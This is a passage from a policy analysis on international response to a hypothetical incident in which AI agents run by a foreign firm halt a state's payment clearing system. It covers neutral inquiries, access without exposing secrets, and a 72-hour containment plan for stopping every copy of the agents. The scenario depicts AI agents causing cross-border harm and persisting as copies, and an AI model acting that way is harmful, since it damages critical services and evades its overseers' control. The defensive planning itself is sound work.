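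A neutral technical team could help if neither government trusts the other's experts. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to check its findings. The organisation's team collected its own samples and sent them to independent laboratories. In April it confirmed which chemical the attackers had used, but did not say who they were. Russia continued to deny responsibility. A similar team for AI incidents could establish which AI agents sent the commands and what their instructions were, and leave governments to decide who was to blame.

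No such body exists for AI. The closest is an international network of government institutes for AI measurement and evaluation, which has already run joint tests, according to the World Internet Conference's report. China was not a founding member, so in a dispute between the United States and China, the team would have to come from elsewhere or include Chinese experts.

### The fear of exposing secrets

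B may refuse a joint inquiry because it would give outsiders more access to the firm's systems than a notification or a hotline call does. Such access can be used for spying, as when American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Press reports of this in January 1999 badly damaged the inspectors' reputation for neutrality.

An inquiry can be much narrower than B fears. Investigators do not need the model's weights to find out what the agents were told to do. The firm could run agreed searches on its own computers while neutral observers watch, and release only the answers. Investigators could learn, for example, whether any instruction mentioned the clearing system, or whether anyone changed the agents' settings in the week before the halt. The observers would need to check that the search program worked properly and covered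 all the logs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access procedure offers a precedent. A state facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and restrict what inspectors see, but it must try to resolve their doubts by other means. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure is untested in the cases where it would be most contentious.

These arrangements probably won't satisfy B if the firm also works for B's armed forces. B might then admit neutral experts but not A's. A should prefer that to B refusing all outside experts, because even a partial inquiry could reveal tampering by C.

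### The first three days

The following plan gives times in hours from when payments stop. The last column shows what A needs to know before taking each step. "Nothing" means the step makes sense whoever or whatever caused the halt.

| Hours | What state A does | What it must know first |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Cuts the clearing system's outside connections. Saves the logs and the memory of the affected machines before restarting them. | Nothing |
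| 1–3 | Moves wages and other urgent payments to backups. Changes passwords and keys. Keeps its armed forces at their normal readiness unless the agents have reached their networks. | Nothing |
| 3–5 | Blocks the addresses that send commands, for 24 hours. Tells the public that payments have stopped and the cause is unknown. | Which machines |
| 5–8 | Asks the firm and the cloud provider to suspend the agents and keep all records. Sends B's government a copy, the list of blocked addresses and a hash of A's logs, and asks for a hash of the firm's. | Which machines |
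| 8–12 | Checks whether commands are still arriving at the blocked connections. Has a second team review the evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions. | Nothing |
| 12–24 | If B has answered, agrees on a single moment to stop every known copy. If not, tries other contacts in B and asks a government both trust to deliver the message. | Which machines |
| 24–48 | Searches for remaining copies and reconnects the system in stages. Invites B and a neutral team to a joint inquiry. | Nothing |
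| 48–72 | If B is helping, begins the inquiry and keeps accusations out of public statements. If B knows of the agents and refuses to stop them, protests and considers a countermeasure. | What B's government knew and did |

State A may have to move faster if the agents reach hospitals or military networks. It should then go straight to State B's leaders, because lower-level officials may not be able to stop the agents in time.

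The hardest decision is whether to enter the data centre without B's permission. A should consider this only if the agents are still doing serious harm, A's backups are failing, and both the provider and B have received a clear request and had enough time to act on it. If cutting the connections has stopped the commands from reaching the clearing system, A can keep waiting for B to reply.
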